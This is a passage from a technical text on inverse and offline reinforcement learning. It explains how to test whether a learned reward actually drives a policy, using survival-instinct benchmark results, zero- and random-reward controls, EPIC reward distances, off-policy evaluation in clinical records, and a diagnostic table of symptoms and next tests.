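Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect in standard benchmarks. In each data set, they replaced the true reward for every transition with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They tested five offline algorithms, two of which (ATAC and PSPI) are provably pessimistic. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, on 15 data sets from three simulated robots and on 15 robot-arm tasks.

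The table gives some of the scores, averaged over ten runs, on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). The medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data are the same kinds used in the Offline ML-IRL tests.

| Data set | Algorithm | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | ATAC | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
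| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | ATAC | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopper's medium data, training with any of the three wrong rewards produced a better policy than training with the true one, and a much better policy than cloning. When trained with all rewards set to zero, the robot stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data.

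Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward while staying within the states and actions in the data. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It produces good behaviour if every policy that stays within the data and does well under the recorded reward also does well under the true reward.

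This condition holds when an optimal expert produced all the data, because the only way to stay within the data is to do what the expert did. It can also hold for poor data. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so longer recordings are generally better, and an agent that avoids running out of data also avoids falling. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favour good behaviour over bad. The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, and the planner needs a reward to choose among them.

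The constraint takes into account where an action leads, which cloning does not. If we add (2, L, 1) to D_E, from an attempt stopped as soon as the agent reached state 1, a clone that copies the recorded frequencies goes left from state 2 half the time. The pessimistic planner still goes right under both wrong rewards, because D_E contains no action from state 1 and L in state 2 is therefore valued at 0.9 × −20 = −18. If we also add (1, L, 1), the agent can stay in state 1 without leaving the data. L and R then tie in state 2 under the zero reward, and under the reversed reward the agent goes left and earns nothing. Only planning with the true reward still reliably earns 8.1. The wider coverage has made the policy depend on the reward, so errors in the reward are more harmful but also easier to detect.

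To measure how much a data set favours good behaviour by itself, Li and colleagues propose

estimated bias = J\* / max{ J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0 }

where J\* is the estimated optimal return and the other three are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. If we take 100 as the optimal score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. A high value means that a good score on that data set is weak evidence about the reward.

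Some of the earlier results may not show that a learned reward helped. Offline ML-IRL reached 95% of the expert's return on the hopper with one demonstration, using medium-expert data for its dynamics model. On the same kind of data, ATAC scored 106.4 with a reward of zero. The proof of the survival instinct also covers MOPO, the planner in Offline ML-IRL, so pessimism could account for much of the hopper result. Offline ML-IRL's score of 89 on the half-cheetah is better evidence that the learned reward contributed, since the five algorithms scored between 46 and 81 there with zero rewards.

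The information can also come from how people mark the end of an episode. For the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues used 10 clean and 100 noisy trajectories per task, cut off failures after 500 steps, and flagged each success as a final state. The flag in effect makes a success last forever, whereas the data for a failure stop at the cutoff. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed reward, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. Without the flags, successes and failures would have had the same length, and the data would not generally have favoured success.

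These results somewhat overstate how well a batch learner would perform with the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each data set and reward by choosing the setting with the best true performance, which a batch learner cannot do.

### A correct reward that fails

The opposite mistake is to blame the reward when the policy step failed. In the corridor example, LSPI trained only on expert data could turn left even with a correct reward, because of the default value for untried actions. The survival-instinct experiments include a more surprising example.

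For the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues removed the transitions on which the robot fell before training on the wrong rewards, so that falling would not count as a way to stay within the data. As a check, they also trained on the true reward with these transitions removed. On the hopper's expert data, IQL's score dropped from 110.3 to 24.3 and CQL's from 101.2 to 0.6, while ATAC's stayed at about 111. They suspect that training became less stable without any final states. Someone who saw only the IQL or CQL result might easily have concluded that the reward was bad.

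The same check also shows why such comparisons need to use the same transitions in both runs. On the hopper's medium-expert data, IQL scored 109.2 with the true reward and 52.8 with zero reward, but the zero-reward run had some transitions removed. With those transitions also removed from the true-reward run, IQL scored only 77.9. More than half of the apparent effect of the reward therefore came from the change in the data.

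### The checks in order

If a simulator or exact model exists, the most informative check is to optimise the learned reward there. An experimenter who knows the true reward can use it to score the resulting policy. Otherwise, people can judge an outcome, such as whether the robot finished the task. If this policy is good but the one learned from the batch data is poor, the problem is in the policy-learning step. If both are poor, the reward is probably wrong, although the experimenter should first test the optimiser on a known reward in the same simulator. If the simulator policy is poor but the batch policy is good, the reward is bad and the batch planner's conservatism has masked it. When several policies are optimal for the learned reward, the experimenter should report the worst of them, because every policy is optimal for a zero reward and the optimiser could return a good one by luck.

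The next check replaces the learned reward with zero, with positive and negative constants, and with random values, while leaving the data and all settings unchanged. Shuffling the learned reward, so that the same values are assigned to the wrong transitions, also helps because it keeps the rewards the same size relative to the penalty for leaving the data.

- If the replacements do as well as the learned reward, the data and the planner are enough to explain the policy. The reward may still be right, but the score is no evidence for it.
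- If only the learned reward does well, it has contributed something that the data and planner did not supply.
- If the replacements do better, the learned reward is doing harm. Contaminated labels are one possible cause.
- If zero and a constant give different policies, the planner has failed the constant-shift test described for LSPI.

The experimenter should then vary the expert and non-expert sets separately. Non-expert transitions can be used both to infer the reward and to compute the policy, so this requires two experiments. One changes the data used to infer the reward, and the other keeps the reward fixed and changes the data used for planning. The table shows the results for the corridor as true returns from state 2, using the two rewards that SCIRL's heuristic inferred earlier and a default value of −20.

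| Data used to infer the reward | Planning with the three expert steps | Planning with all eight transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstration | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Demonstration without its last step | 8.1 | 0 |

Both rewards look fine in the first column alone. In the second row, adding transitions to the planner's data lowers the return because the planner can now optimise a reward that favours moving between states 2 and 3. If the score falls as coverage improves, the reward may therefore be at fault. If the score rises, coverage was limiting the policy. An improvement from adding only demonstrations, with the planning data fixed, suggests that the reward was the limitation.

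Holding out demonstrations tests whether the reward explains expert behaviour that the learner has not seen. The held-out data should be whole trajectories, because neighbouring steps are often nearly identical and a random split of steps would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. The check needs at least two demonstrations, and with five the learner can leave out each in turn. If the reward explains the training trajectories much better than the held-out ones, there are too few demonstrations for the number of features.

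Tests should also start the policy in states that the expert never visited. In the corridor, the reward with 0.85 in state 1 would predict every held-out demonstration correctly, and its error would appear only in a test that starts in state 1. A policy may fail such a test because the demonstrations left the reward undetermined, or because the planner had no data showing a way back to the states the expert visited. Repeating the test with an exact model of the environment distinguishes these two causes.

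Finally, a clone trained on the same data gives a baseline. If the batch learner has non-expert transitions, the baseline should include a cloning method that can use them. If the clone does equally well, the reward brings no benefit in the present environment, though it might after a change in the dynamics. Beating the clone doesn't show that the reward helped unless the learner also beats the zero-reward run, because on the hopper's medium data a learner trained with zero reward beat the clone by 41 points.

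### Why held-out fit may not predict policy quality

One reward can predict unseen data better than another without leading to a better policy. Zhou and Biyik (2026) report a clear case in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They compared five ways of representing a learner's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. The learners inferred rewards from 60 comparisons between pairs of 50-step trajectory segments, and Zhou and Biyik scored each reward by the probability it gave to held-out comparisons. These scores differed markedly between methods.

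Zhou and Biyik then used each reward to label a fixed data set and trained a policy on it with IQL. Averaged over the tasks, the policies all performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. They also included a zero-reward control for each task. In most tasks, the true reward gave the best performance and the zero reward the worst, so the reward usually did matter. But they note that when the data come only from experts, the reward has little effect on an offline algorithm, which then behaves like behavioral cloning.

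Part of the mismatch comes from what the held-out score measures. Suppose one trajectory has a return 1 higher than another, and the annotator always prefers it. Under the usual preference model, a reward on the correct scale gives this choice a probability of 0.73. Dividing that reward by 10 lowers the probability to 0.52, a much worse fit, but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, a reward may rank nearly every held-out pair correctly but be wrong in one state that the policy learns to reach. That error barely changes the average held-out score, but it may determine the entire policy that the optimiser finds.

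Held-out fit is probably less informative in IRL than in this preference-based setting. Preferences compare good and bad behaviour directly, and in the main experiments a program generated them from the true reward. Held-out demonstrations contain only what the expert chose, so the trivial reward that restates the demonstrations fits them perfectly wherever the expert is consistent. The 2026 experiments show that a better fit does not replace testing the policy, but they don't show how weak the link is for rewards learned from demonstrations.

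### Distances between rewards

A policy test also covers only the environment it is run in. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), measures the distance between two rewards without training a policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

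C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. Adding potential-based shaping to the reward changes the first term, but the other terms cancel that change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling.

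We can calculate this for the corridor, using uniform distributions over all states, actions and next states. If a reward depends only on the state, its standard form is γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return of its optimal policy from state 2 | From state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping, as a function of state and next state | 0 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
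| SCIRL with exact feature expectations | 0.09 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| SCIRL with the expert-only heuristic | 0.36 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| (0.85, 0, 0, 1) | 0.41 | 8.1 | 0 |
| The same shaped reward, stored by state and action | 0.66 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| SCIRL from the cut-off demonstration | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The two shaped rewards are identical for every step possible in the original corridor, so a policy test there could not distinguish them. They differ for impossible steps, such as choosing R and moving left, which EPIC deliberately includes because they may become possible elsewhere. When someone reverses the controls, the version stored by action fails, as before, but the version stored by state and next state still leads to the goal.

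The distance is a poor guide to harm in the present environment, however. The reward at 0.66 is harmless in this corridor, while the one at 0.41 fails from state 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising one reward in place of another is at most

16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those of the two optimal policies. With uniform coverage, K is 32 in the corridor, so the bound multiplies the distance by 5,120‖R‖₂. It is informative only for tiny distances. No distance can give a lower bound on the loss in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and any reward is harmless.

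EPIC also needs a true reward, or a trusted substitute, to compare with, so it suits benchmarks better than applications. When neither is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a reward that many of them agree on is more likely to be right. This approach is reasonable if the data are independent. If every method learned from the same demonstration with its last step missing, their agreement would be weak evidence that the reward was right.

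### When there is no simulator

Hospitals cannot try out a policy to see whether its reward was right, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from records of decisions made under other policies. One common method reweights the recorded trajectories by ratios of action probabilities, as Relative Entropy IRL does. When trajectories are long, few of them get much weight. A policy that always goes right in the corridor matches only one in 1,024 random trajectories of ten steps. A fixed treatment policy that agrees with the clinicians on 90% of hourly decisions would match a complete 48-hour record about 0.6% of the time, if the disagreements were independent. Reweighting also cannot evaluate treatments that clinicians never give, because the records contain no examples of them. Estimating values with a Q-function or dynamics model is an alternative, but it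 is prone to the same extrapolation errors as the policy step.

IRL also makes evaluation harder because the records contain no true reward. Scoring the policy by the learned reward would be circular, so the evaluation needs an outcome that was not used to learn the reward, such as survival or length of stay.

Even a large data set can produce a misleading reward if clinicians acted on information that nobody recorded. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may assign B the higher reward, making the doctors appear wrong a quarter of the time.

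Off-policy evaluation fails on the same records. Suppose the right treatment always succeeds and the wrong one always fails. Every recorded patient did well, so the estimated success rate is 100% both for giving everyone A and for giving everyone B. The true rates are 25% for A and 75% for B. More records of the same kind would not correct either estimate.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information missing from the data would be needed to make the experts' choices look optimal. Their method first fits one reward to all the patients. It then keeps that reward fixed and finds the smallest additional reward for each patient that explains the choices the shared reward doesn't. The additions apply to particular regions of the recorded measurements, so they also indicate where the records are inadequate.

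In simulated navigation tasks, the average size of the additions was 1.2 and 1.1 when one hidden fact determined the expert's route, and 2.7 when there were two independent facts. In a cancer simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state. They then used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure:

| Recorded information given to the learner | Agreement with clinicians, one shared reward | Agreement with patient-specific additions | Average size of the additions |
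|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The rise in agreement is weak evidence for the method, because each patient has up to 120 adjustable coefficients fitted to the same choices they are supposed to explain. The last column is more convincing, because the additions shrank when the learner received useful measurements and hardly changed when it received unhelpful ones. Still, the method assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal, so it would count mistakes and differences in habit as missing information. It also doesn't recover what was missing. Benac and colleagues suggest treating a large value as a reason to collect better data or to be cautious about off-policy evaluation.

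Without estimating any return, an analyst can still train policies on the learned reward, on a zero reward and on random rewards, then compare the treatments they choose in the recorded states. If the choices are almost the same, the reward has little influence on the policy, whether or not the policy is good. When there are few enough states to count, PIRLO, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues, can also reject some rewards using only the records, though its guarantee assumes that the recorded state contains everything the expert used.

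### Symptoms, causes and next tests

In the table, "exact model" includes a reliable simulator. Each row ends with another test because most symptoms have more than one possible cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and random rewards do as well as the learned one | Pessimism and good data produce the behaviour | Optimise the learned reward in an exact model, or plan with more varied transitions |
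| The batch policy is good and the exact-model policy is poor | A cautious planner is hiding a bad reward | Check that the demonstrations are complete, then infer the reward again |
| The batch policy is poor and the exact-model policy is good | Missing transitions, default values or unstable training | Add untried actions near the expert's path, shift the reward by a constant, and try a second planner |
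| Both policies are poor | A wrong reward, or an optimiser that does not work | Run the same optimiser on a known reward |
| A zero reward does better than the learned one | The learned reward favours bad behaviour, perhaps because of contaminated labels | Infer the reward again without the suspect non-expert data |
| The score falls as non-expert transitions are added | Contaminated labels, or a bad reward that poor coverage had hidden | Keep the reward fixed and add the transitions only to the planning data |
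| The reward fits the training trajectories but not the held-out ones | Too few demonstrations or too many features | Remove features or add demonstrations, with the planning data fixed |
| The reward fits held-out trajectories but the policy is poor | A reward error outside the expert's states, or a failed policy step | Optimise the reward in an exact model |
| The policy works from the expert's states but not from others | An undetermined reward, or no recorded way back | Start from the same states in an exact model |
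| A clone does equally well | The reward adds nothing in this environment | Compare the two after changing the dynamics |
| Experts act differently in identical recorded states | Unrecorded information or inconsistent experts | Ask the experts what they used, record it, and see whether the differences shrink |
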